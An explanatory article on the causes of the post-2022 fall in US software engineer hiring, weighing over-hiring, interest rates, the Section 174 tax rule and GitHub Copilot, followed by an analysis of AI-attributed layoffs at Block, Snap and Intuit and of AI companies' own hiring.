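Hiring of software engineers began to fall in spring 2022, before companies had AI tools good enough to cause it. AI may still have made the fall deeper or longer. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) attributes between 10% and 51% of the fall in technical hiring at large companies from 2022 to 2024 to GitHub Copilot, depending on the assumptions. The main rival explanations are that companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, that interest rates rose, and that a change in US tax law made developers more expensive. All three affected companies at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

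### Too much hiring during the pandemic

A company can cut hiring drastically even if it needs as many engineers as it already has. Suppose it starts a boom year with 100 engineers, 15 leave, and it wants to grow to 115, so it hires 30. The next year, 17 leave. If the company decides that 115 engineers are enough, it hires 17, which is 43% fewer than the year before. If it decides it needs only 108, it can shrink without layoffs by hiring 10, which is two-thirds fewer.

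There was a hiring boom to correct. At the companies Raymond and Dillon studied, the number of software engineers grew by an average of 13.4% between September 2021 and September 2022. Monthly technical hires rose from 2.5% to 3.0% of technical staff during 2021, then started falling in March 2022.

Over-hiring is harder to establish, because no dataset records how many engineers a company needs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, lists over-hiring, interest rates and remote work as possible reasons young developers' employment started falling when AI was still very limited.

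The effect of over-hiring should also wear off. Once a company has shrunk to the size it wants, it has to replace everyone who leaves, so hiring recovers. But according to Live Data, US hires of software engineers were still falling in the year to April 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that, relative to other occupations, employment in AI-exposed occupations was already back to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later decline among young workers did more than undo the boom. Over-hiring therefore explains the steep drop in 2022 and 2023 better than the weak hiring since.

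### Higher interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher rates can reduce the hiring of engineers because companies often pay for software years before it earns anything. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on engineers now to build a product that will bring in $1.3 million in five years. At an interest rate of 1%, that income is worth about $1.24 million today, so the project makes sense. At 6%, it is worth about $970,000, and the company would earn more by leaving its money in the bank.

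The main case for this explanation comes from *Looking for the Ladder*, by Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google. They analysed 238 million US job postings and found that postings in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. About 38% of workers in that fifth are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% of workers in the least exposed fifth. They argue that these industries are especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Postings in exposed occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

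Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that AI-exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. However, their measure mostly reflects makers of physical goods, not software companies. Iscenko and Curto Millet's figures describe broad industries and don't show that rates affected engineers more than other staff.

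The timing does not perfectly fit interest rates as the cause either. Postings peaked within weeks of the first increase, so if rates caused the fall, companies must have been reacting partly to increases they expected. The gap between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI also kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, though borrowing can stay expensive after rates stop rising.

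Crane and Soto tested whether coder employment had slowed only because the industries that employ coders had slowed. They calculated how many coders there would have been if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. If a software company with 100 employees and 40 coders shrinks to 90 employees, this method predicts 36 coders. If the company has only 33, something has reduced its need for coders in particular. After this adjustment, they found that coder employment was still growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT.

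Interest rates could explain this remaining slowdown only if they hurt coders more than others in the same industries, for example because companies cancelled new software projects first. The result is consistent with an effect of AI, but also with companies having hired too many coders, or with a tax change that affected developers' pay more than salespeople's.

### The tax rule on research spending

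Until 2022, US companies could deduct the full cost of research and development from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. A 2017 law ended this for tax years beginning after 31 December 2021. Under Section 174 of the tax code, companies then had to spread the deduction over five years for research in the United States and 15 years for research abroad, according to The Tax Adviser's *Defining software development costs*. Developers' pay counted as research spending.

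The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* gives the example of a company that earns $1 million a year and spends all of it on five engineers. In 2021, it had no taxable profit. In 2022, it could deduct only 10% of its engineers' pay, which left a taxable profit of $900,000 on paper. At the corporate tax rate of 21%, it owed $189,000, almost the cost of an engineer.

The deduction for each year's spending was 10% in the first year, 20% in each of the next four and 10% in the sixth. If the company's income and spending stayed the same, the deductions would gradually catch up:

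| Year under the rule | Share of a year's pay that the company can deduct | Tax owed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $189,000 |
| 2 | 30% | $147,000 |
| 3 | 50% | $105,000 |
| 4 | 70% | $63,000 |
| 5 | 90% | $21,000 |
| 6 | 100% | $0 |

The rule therefore mainly caused a shortage of cash that eased over time. This could ruin a small company without savings, but was much less serious for a rich one. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) calculates that the rule cuts the present value of the tax benefit from $63.8 million to $53.0 million for a company that spends $304 million on research and has enough profit to use the deductions. That is equivalent to research costing about 3.6% more.

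Cowx and colleagues measured the effect with a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. If research spending rises from $100 million to $104 million at affected companies and from $100 million to $109 million at unaffected ones, the estimated effect is a $5 million fall, even though both groups spent more. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

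The rule applied first to companies whose financial year ended in December 2022, so they could be compared with companies not yet affected, whose year ended in September, October or November. Research spending at the affected companies fell by 4.5% relative to the average, and by 11.6% at the most research-intensive ones. Companies with plenty of cash largely maintained their research and cut share buybacks and other investment instead.

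These figures measure spending at public companies, not jobs, but a small cut in spending could mean a larger percentage cut in hiring. For example, a company with 100 engineers that normally hires 30 a year could save 4.5% of their cost by hiring four or five fewer, which would cut hiring by about 15%. The rule could therefore have been a significant cause of weak hiring in the year it took effect.

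Quartz reported that the change had helped cause mass layoffs in technology. The head of an 11-person company told LeadDev that the rule treated paying a developer "like buying a truck". Such accounts make it plausible that small companies hired fewer people, but they can't show how many fewer.

There are two good reasons to doubt that the tax rule was the main cause of the fall in hiring. First, many companies had expected Congress to repeal it before it took effect and had made no plans for it, so it is unlikely to have made them cut hiring in spring 2022. Second, technology postings fell more sharply in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and France than in the United States. The rule didn't apply to European employers' taxes at home, though it may have discouraged American companies from employing engineers in Europe.

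Congress mostly reversed the rule in 2025, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Software job postings started to recover that year, so cheaper hiring is one possible reason, along with coding agents.

### What the 2022 start can and cannot rule out

Iscenko and Curto Millet's strongest argument against AI as the main cause is that postings peaked at least six months before ChatGPT's release. Companies could not build their own products on ChatGPT's technology until March 2023, and a version with data protection for businesses came out only that August. Yet almost half of the fall in employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Companies across the country are unlikely to have tested AI, redesigned their work around it and cut hiring within about six months.

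Researchers found a similar pattern in Sweden, where the central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022. In an analysis published by ProMarket, they examined all advertisements on the public employment service's job site and found little evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall in postings.

The timing argument rules out AI as the cause of the initial fall, but AI could still be a reason hiring stayed low. Suppose higher interest rates cut a company's annual hiring from 100 people to 60 in 2022, and hiring would have recovered to 80 by 2024 without AI. If the company still hires only 60 people in 2024, AI accounts for 20 of the 40 missing hires. A chart of the company's hiring would show no new drop after ChatGPT's release, because AI's effect was to prevent a recovery.

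Later evidence on timing is more consistent with an effect of AI. Wang and colleagues found that job advertising shifted away from work AI could speed up. The shift began in the same quarter that the business version of ChatGPT appeared. By mid-2025, 62% of the large companies in Raymond and Dillon's study, all of which employed software engineers and used GitHub, had adopted Copilot. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that only 12% of large US businesses were using AI to produce goods or services by the third quarter of 2025, which seems too few to have changed the job market, but that figure covers every industry.

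### Little change in the overall mix of jobs

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has tracked whether workers have moved between occupations unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. Its earlier reports found broad stability, according to a summary its researchers wrote for Brookings and an article in Fortune (2026).

The Lab's more recent analysis, from mid-2026, found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. According to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, the mix of occupations changed slightly faster in the months after AI's launch than it did with earlier technologies, but the overall pattern was similar to that seen as computers spread in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

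This is good evidence against mass unemployment caused by AI, but a poor test of what happened to software engineers. Developers are only about 1.4% of US workers, according to Crane and Soto. If a fifth of them lost their jobs and found work in other occupations, the overall mix of jobs would change by less than 0.3 percentage points, which changes in other occupations could easily hide.

### Why comparing AI users with other companies can mislead

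Raymond and Dillon show that comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't can give badly misleading estimates of its effect. When they looked at companies before and after adopting Copilot, hiring appeared to fall by about 5% while technical headcount rose by about 2%. When they compared eventual adopters with other companies before and after ChatGPT's release, hiring appeared to fall by about 10% while headcount rose by about 7%.

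Companies that later adopted Copilot had hired especially fast during the 2021 hiring boom. That largely explains both why they had more staff afterwards and why their hiring fell further. A researcher could therefore use the same data to argue that AI creates jobs or that it destroys them.

### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

To avoid this problem, Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews, which they treated as affecting when companies adopted Copilot but unrelated to hiring.

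All 5,414 companies in the study already paid for GitHub's service for storing and managing code, and they regularly reviewed their contracts. In a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers must approve a new software tool, and a scheduled review is a convenient time to buy Copilot because it brings them together. Raymond and Dillon used the review dates on record in December 2022, one month before Copilot launched for large companies. A company with a review in February 2023 was therefore likely to adopt Copilot sooner than one with a review in October, although neither had chosen its date with Copilot in mind.

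Companies with early and late reviews differed in size but were otherwise similar, including in how fast they had been hiring. Larger companies had earlier reviews because GitHub's sales staff had tended to approach the largest customers early in the calendar year. Allowing for different trends at large and small companies barely changed the results.

The analysis has three steps:

1. Compare Copilot adoption at companies that have had their review with adoption at companies still waiting for theirs. Economists call this the first stage.
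2. Compare changes in hiring at the same two groups of companies. This is a difference-in-differences comparison, repeated as more companies reach their reviews.
3. Divide the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption.

The third step is necessary because most reviews didn't change whether a company had Copilot a year later. Some companies would have adopted it anyway, and others still hadn't. For example, 20 out of 100 companies might have Copilot only because their review came up. If hiring across all 100 is about 7% lower and the review affected hiring only through Copilot, those 20 must have cut their hiring by roughly a third.

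Raymond and Dillon ran the analysis on monthly and quarterly data. They measured changes in hiring in log points, which are close to percentages when the change is small. A change of *x* log points equals a percentage change of e^*x* − 1.

| One year after the review | Monthly data | Quarterly data |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of having adopted Copilot | 19.3 percentage points | 21.5 percentage points |
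| Effect of the review on technical hiring | −0.079 log points (−7.6%) | −0.073 log points (−7.0%) |
| Effect of adopting Copilot on technical hiring | −0.41 log points (−34%) | −0.340 log points (−29%) |

In the paper's summary, the 7.6% fall comes from monthly data and the 29% fall from quarterly data, so dividing 7.6% by 20 percentage points doesn't give 29%. The quarterly calculation is −0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340, and e^−0.340 is 0.71, a fall of 29%.

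The 7.6% estimate is barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 14% to almost no change. The 29% estimate is much less certain, with an interval from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. Together, the estimates are good evidence that Copilot reduced hiring, but they give only a rough idea of how much.

### Could something else have happened at the reviews?

The method works only if contract reviews affect hiring through Copilot alone. If companies set their annual budgets when they review contracts, budget cuts could explain the fall in hiring.

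Raymond and Dillon found that reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring. Reviews after the launch had no detectable effect on the hiring of accountants, which should also have fallen if companies were freezing recruitment. Technical hiring fell gradually, starting about five months after the review, whereas a budget cut would probably have reduced it faster.

The accountant test is fairly convincing. The test of earlier reviews is weaker because it covers only the first two quarters after each review, and most of the fall after Copilot's launch came in the third and fourth quarters. It could therefore have missed the effect of a budget cut that was slow to reduce hiring.

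### Fewer hires, but no detectable loss of staff

Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in separations, so companies don't seem to have laid off engineers or pushed them out. They also found no detectable change in technical headcount, but Copilot may still have reduced it. The average company had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6% fall in hiring means about 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2% of technical staff. They estimated that headcount fell by 1.6%, which is close to 2% but too small to distinguish from chance.

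The effect could grow much larger for a company that adopted Copilot because of its review. An average company that cut hiring by 29% for a full year and kept losing staff at the usual rate would end up with about 62 fewer technical workers, or 7.5% of the total.

Companies also advertised about 14% fewer technical jobs a year after their review, though this estimate is less certain. They left advertisements up for about as long as before. The fall in hiring therefore seems to have come mostly from companies wanting fewer people, not from slower recruitment.

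### Junior coders lost most

Copilot mainly affected junior engineers whose jobs consisted largely of coding. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate, from job descriptions on LinkedIn profiles, how much of each role involved writing, testing, explaining or fixing code. The average was 47% for software engineers and 7% for systems engineers.

Adopting Copilot reduced quarterly hiring of junior software engineers by about 40%, with a confidence interval from a 72% fall to a 1% rise. Junior hiring did not fall in less code-intensive technical roles, so the share of junior technical hires going into code-intensive roles dropped from 72% to 52%. This result supports the payroll studies' finding that young developers lost the most, and it comes from a stronger method.

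The study found no detectable fall in total hiring of experienced software engineers, but its estimate is consistent with anything from a 56% fall to a 64% rise. Companies also became more selective. New hires into experienced roles had about 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points. Companies filled about 13% fewer of these jobs from outside, while the number they filled with existing staff did not detectably change. An experienced engineer looking for a new employer may therefore have found fewer openings even if total hiring held steady.

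Companies hired fewer beginners, even though experiments have found that AI raises beginners' productivity the most. As a possible explanation, Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior coding tasks are easier to separate from the rest of a job. A manager can give a beginner a well-defined function to write, and an experienced engineer can now give the same task to Copilot. An experienced engineer's coding is harder to hand over because it involves making design decisions and taking responsibility for the result.

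### How much of the fall does Copilot explain?

Average quarterly technical hiring at the companies fell 29%, from 55.3 people in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. The estimated effect of adopting Copilot is also a 29% fall, but the match is a coincidence. Many companies had not adopted Copilot by 2024, and their hiring fell steeply too. Among companies that never adopted it during the study, monthly hires fell from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

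Raymond and Dillon calculated Copilot's share of the fall under three assumptions:

| Assumption | Quarterly hires lost per company | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every company experienced the average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only companies that adopted because of their review cut hiring | 3.1 | 19% |
| Every adopter cut hiring as much as those companies did | 8.1 | 51% |

The first two figures are probably too low, because they leave out companies that would have adopted Copilot with or without a review. The third includes them, but is based on the assumption that Copilot affected their hiring as much as it did other adopters'. These companies may have cut hiring more than the others, or less, for instance because they used AI to take on more projects.

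Raymond and Dillon conclude that wider economic conditions account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. That is a reasonable summary of the three estimates, but it treats 51% as the most that Copilot could explain, which they acknowledge isn't a strict upper limit. Their method also can't divide the rest of the fall among interest rates, over-hiring, the tax rule and other uses of AI.

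Copilot's share would be smaller if the calculation started from the peak of the boom. Hiring began falling in March 2022, so the 2022 average already includes part of a decline that happened before these companies could buy Copilot.

The result also doesn't necessarily apply to the whole economy. The companies employ about 38% of US programming staff, but they are large and well established, with an average of 8,284 employees. Engineers they didn't hire may have found jobs at smaller companies, which would make the overall effect smaller. If companies using Copilot took customers from competitors, who then hired less, the overall effect could be larger.

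Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. The study relies on GitHub's internal records, which other researchers can't easily check. Microsoft wouldn't obviously benefit from one result over another, since a tool that lets companies hire fewer beginners could attract some customers and embarrass others.

The data end in June 2025, before coding agents spread through large companies. Anthropic launched the business version of Claude Code that August, and Cursor, a competing coding tool, followed in October. During most of the study, Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions, so its effects are a poor guide to the effects of agents that can complete whole tasks. Agents could reduce hiring of experienced engineers too, or increase it by making new software cheaper to build. Researchers could use the same method to find out, because AI companies often sell new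 tools through existing contracts with scheduled reviews.

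## Have employers replaced engineers with AI, and do AI companies still hire them?

Some employers have cut thousands of jobs and credited AI, but there is little evidence that AI had taken over the work of the people who left. Block, Snap and Intuit, three technology companies that made large cuts in 2026, all had other reasons to shrink. AI companies have kept hiring engineers, but this contradicts their leaders' forecasts less than critics suggest.

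### Block: nearly half the staff

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, had more than 10,000 staff in late February 2026, when it said it would cut over 4,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026). He expected most companies to make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026).

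Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, defended this explanation in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). Block had used its own AI agent, goose, for about 18 months, and Ahuja said staff had used such tools to build a risk assessment model in a fraction of the three months it used to take. She answered critics who blamed over-hiring by pointing to gross profit per employee. It was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while Block grew to around 13,000 people, then rose to $1 million in 2025. Block's targets implied about $2 million in 2026.

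That last doubling comes almost entirely from the layoffs and expected profit growth. Block expected gross profit to grow by 18%, and dividing 118% of the profit among 60% of the staff gives 1.97 times as much per person. Profit per person would rise by this much whether AI, the remaining staff or nobody did the work of those laid off, as long as customers kept paying. The earlier rise to $1 million is better evidence that Block could earn more with fewer people, but AI need not be the reason. Dorsey pointed out that the company had expanded into lending and banking.

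Ahuja also reported a 40% improvement per engineer since September, though it is unclear whether she meant the code they shipped or their use of AI tools. If each engineer produced 40% more, Block could have made the same amount of software with 29% fewer engineers, which is a smaller reduction than its company-wide cut.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider Block a classic case of AI washing. They point out that its headcount had more than tripled during the pandemic, and that a data scientist on the Cash App team wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. She left despite being offered a 75% raise to stay, so she had no obvious reason to make the company look good, but she could speak only for the work she had seen. Narayanan and Kapoor also say Block was under massive financial pressure. That fits less well with a 24% rise in quarterly gross profit, although gross profit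 leaves out most staff costs.

The timing is also awkward for Dorsey. Three weeks before the announcement, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that Block was already warning hundreds of employees during annual performance reviews that they might lose their jobs. Dorsey conceded that Block had "over-hired during COVID" but said it had corrected the problem in 2024.

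Dorsey probably believed that AI would let Block run with far fewer people. In April, he told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "to be ahead of it", which suggests he was acting on what he expected AI to do as well as what it had done. Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining employees would have more work in the near term, so AI had evidently not taken over all the work. She also said Block would keep hiring for some jobs, including AI-focused engineering.

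### Snap: an investor had asked for the same cut

On 15 April 2026, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told staff that about 1,000 of them would lose their jobs, including 16% of full-time employees. He also said Snap was closing more than 300 open roles and promised to cut annual costs by over $500 million (Spiegel, 2026, *Organizational Changes at Snap*).

Narayanan and Kapoor write that Spiegel primarily cited AI as the reason for the cuts. But in the memo, he first attributes them to the need for "profitable growth", and only then adds that AI lets teams "reduce repetitive work" and move faster. He presented AI more as a reason Snap could cope with fewer people than as the reason it wanted fewer.

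Snap had strong financial reasons to want fewer employees. It had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026) reported that an activist investor, Irenic Capital Management, had publicly recommended cutting about 1,000 roles, almost exactly the number Snap cut. Narayanan and Kapoor add that about 150 of the jobs were in the augmented reality division and spanned many kinds of work. If AI had been the main cause, the cuts should have fallen on programmers and other staff exposed to AI across the company.

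### Intuit: cutting jobs to pay for AI

Intuit, which makes TurboTax and QuickBooks, announced in May that it would cut about 3,000 of its 18,200 jobs. News reports linked the cuts to AI, partly because Intuit had also announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. But according to Narayanan and Kapoor, its chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the cuts targeted management layers and jobs that mainly involved coordinating other people. Christopher (2026) reported in *Intuit* that the finance chief gave a similar account.

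In Intuit's case, therefore, journalists rather than the employer exaggerated AI's role. But Goodarzi's denial may go slightly too far. According to SiliconANGLE's *Intuit cuts 17% of its staff to focus on AI* (2026), the cuts would free money for AI development. An employee laid off so that Intuit can spend her salary on AI has lost her job partly because of AI, even if no AI system can do her work. Intuit had presented an earlier cut of about 1,800 jobs, in 2024, as a reset around AI, according to Fortune (2026).

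### How many of them were engineers?

When explaining their cuts, none of the three companies said how many of the affected workers were engineers. Spiegel's memo gives no breakdown by occupation, and Goodarzi's description suggests that many of the people Intuit cut were managers and coordinators.

Official layoff notices don't show how many engineers Block laid off. US employers must file notices of many mass layoffs under the federal WARN Act and similar state laws. WARNTracker's *47 WARN Layoff Notices for Block from Jan 2024 to Apr 2026* lists two notices from the day of Block's announcement, covering 61 workers in Colorado and 83 in Arizona, without job titles. Those 144 people are less than 4% of the layoffs Block announced. The number of engineers matters because a layoff of 1,000 people, 100 of them engineers, is much weaker evidence about software engineering than a layoff of 600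 engineers.

### How common is AI washing?

Narayanan and Kapoor say they found the same mismatch between story and reality in every case of AI-driven software layoffs they examined. They also cite three pieces of wider evidence:

- In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it went down better than financial problems.
- An analyst at the research firm Forrester said that nine out of ten companies preparing supposedly AI-driven layoffs had no mature AI application ready to do the work.
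- In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using.

The first result is the most direct evidence of AI washing, though an employer can emphasise AI's role without inventing it. The *Harvard Business Review* survey instead shows executives cutting staff because they expect AI to do the work. They may be wrong about AI, but it is still their actual reason for the cuts.

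Another 39% of the executives had made small or moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, so 60% had made at least some cuts for that reason. Employers who overestimated AI will have to hire again or leave work undone. Narayanan and Kapoor read the tenfold gap between 21% and 2% as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. It could also mean that executives such as Dorsey expect AI to improve quickly and prefer to act early. Rehiring over the next few years would support the first interpretation.

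### New York's disclosure box

Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file layoff notices to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Those that tick it must name the technology. More than 160 companies, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). When Narayanan and Kapoor checked with the state in late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the period (about 0.2%).

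New York employers have attributed almost no mass layoffs to AI, but they have several reasons to leave the box blank. In Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb said that without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that the state added the question to its form without changing the law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. The state also has not made clear what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only reason for a layoff.

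Companies also have different incentives when they address investors than when they fill in a state form. Block's shares rose by about 20% after Dorsey credited AI, and Snap's rose by 8%. Ticking the AI box on New York's form brings no such reward and may attract regulators, unions or reporters. Rogelberg named Amazon among the technology companies that had cited AI as a driver of job cuts, but Amazon left the box blank. The two accounts may not concern the same layoffs, though. AI's part in layoffs is probably smaller than public announcements suggest and larger than the New York notices indicate.

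State legislation may lead to better records. In October 2026, Connecticut began requiring employers to address AI in their layoff notices, and a similar California law takes effect in July 2027, according to Giella. In August 2026, supporters were urging the governor to sign another New York bill, which would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

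### What do counts of AI layoffs measure?

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, publishes a monthly count of the reasons employers give for planned cuts.

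| Count | Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | May 2023–October 2026 | 208,000 | Lichtenberg |
| Challenger | January–November 2025 | 54,694 | Giella |
| Challenger | January–November 2026 | 142,393 | Giella |
| Challenger | May 2026 alone | 38,579 | Lichtenberg |
| Challenger | October 2026 alone | 1,265 | Lichtenberg |

These figures count the cuts that employers attribute to AI, so they can be too high or too low. An employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or dismiss people whose work AI now does and call it restructuring. Employers' explanations can also change quickly. In May 2026, employers blamed AI for about 40% of all announced cuts. In October, they blamed it for about 3%, or 1,265 of the 43,994 cuts recorded in *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). AI did not become less capable between May and October, so the change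 must reflect which companies were cutting and how they explained the cuts.

In November, employers again commonly cited AI as a reason for job cuts, after what Challenger called three quiet months. This time they included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology firms.

The totals also don't show how many engineers lost their jobs. Goldman's economists see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service as well as in some technology jobs. Even if all 208,000 layoffs had been of US software developers, which they were not, they would equal about 12% of the occupation over three and a half years. Many of those people would since have found other engineering jobs, but the count would still include them.

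The larger omission from layoff counts is jobs that disappear without anyone being dismissed. Of the roughly 1,300 positions that Snap eliminated, 300 (almost a quarter) were vacancies, so closing them didn't add to the count. Layoff counts also miss jobs that a company never advertises and departing employees it doesn't replace.

Slower hiring could be the main way that AI reduces engineering jobs, since the best studies find its effect there and not in more departures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have good reason to avoid layoffs, which require severance pay, hurt morale and remove experienced staff whose knowledge is needed to use AI well. In June, Goldman estimated from its own model that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. The 208,000 announced layoffs average about 5,000 a month. The two figures cover different periods and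 the first depends on a model, but the gap is consistent with many jobs disappearing without an announcement.

Layoffs are few now but may increase later. Companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers whose jobs were automated, according to research by Goldman's Joseph Briggs described in Lichtenberg (2026), *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. An employer with growing sales can find other work for engineers whose tasks AI has taken over, but when sales fall, it has to decide which employees it can do without.

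### If AI will replace engineers, why do AI companies hire them?

In February 2026, David Stout, who runs a smaller AI company called webAI, accused AI chief executives of forecasting the end of software engineering while "they're still hiring thousands of engineers". Writing in Fortune, he argued that they needed such forecasts to justify the billions they had raised, because a promise to make people 20% more productive would not be enough. Stout has his own interest, since he wants customers to run AI themselves instead of relying on a few large providers. He gave no hiring figures for any company.

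His charge applies mainly to Amodei, who expected demand for software engineers to eventually fall by 90%, though he made it against the leaders as a group. Pichai had promised to hire more engineers, and the other leaders had not forecast a large fall in demand.

The companies' hiring also began to change. In January 2026, Altman said OpenAI would grow much more slowly. Slower growth still means hiring. If a company with 1,000 engineers slows its growth from 50% a year to 20%, for example, it adds 200 engineers in a year instead of 500. By October, juniors made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. Meta had planned to add technical staff in 2025, but by May 2026 Rogelberg listed it among the companies citing AI as a cause of job cuts.

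A fair test of whether these companies are replacing engineers would track the number of engineers at each company, by level of experience, and compare it with how fast the company's work was growing. Total headcount would be a poor test. Alphabet, for example, could grow by hiring salespeople, lawyers and managers while its engineering teams shrank.

A fast-growing company can sensibly hire engineers now even if it expects to need fewer later. The table shows a hypothetical company that starts with 1,000 engineers. In this example, AI doubles each engineer's output every two years, while the company's workload grows quickly at first and then slowly.

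| Period | Growth in work | Growth in output per engineer | Engineers needed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1,000 |
| First two years | 3 times | 2 times | 1,500 |
| Next two years | 1.2 times | 2 times | 900 |

The company hires 500 engineers and then needs 600 fewer, even though AI improves at the same pace throughout. Its managers could have predicted the drop when they started hiring. Hiring would still have been the right decision, because the company needed the extra engineers for two years to serve its customers.

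This defence works well for a forecast that demand will fall at some unspecified date, but less well for Amodei's statement in January 2026 that within six to twelve months AI might do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. A company that was sure of this would have little reason to hire an engineer who needed several months to learn its systems. But Amodei said "might", and a company that sees even a 50% chance of being wrong would take a serious risk by not recruiting. Anthropic's hiring therefore suggests that the company was not counting on the earliest date, but it doesn't show that Amodei's forecast was insincere.

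AI companies' hiring is weak evidence about software engineering jobs overall. Demand for their products has grown unusually fast, and they employ engineers to build the systems that might replace engineers elsewhere. Another 10,000 engineers hired in the United States would equal about 0.6% of the country's software developers, and many would probably come from other employers.
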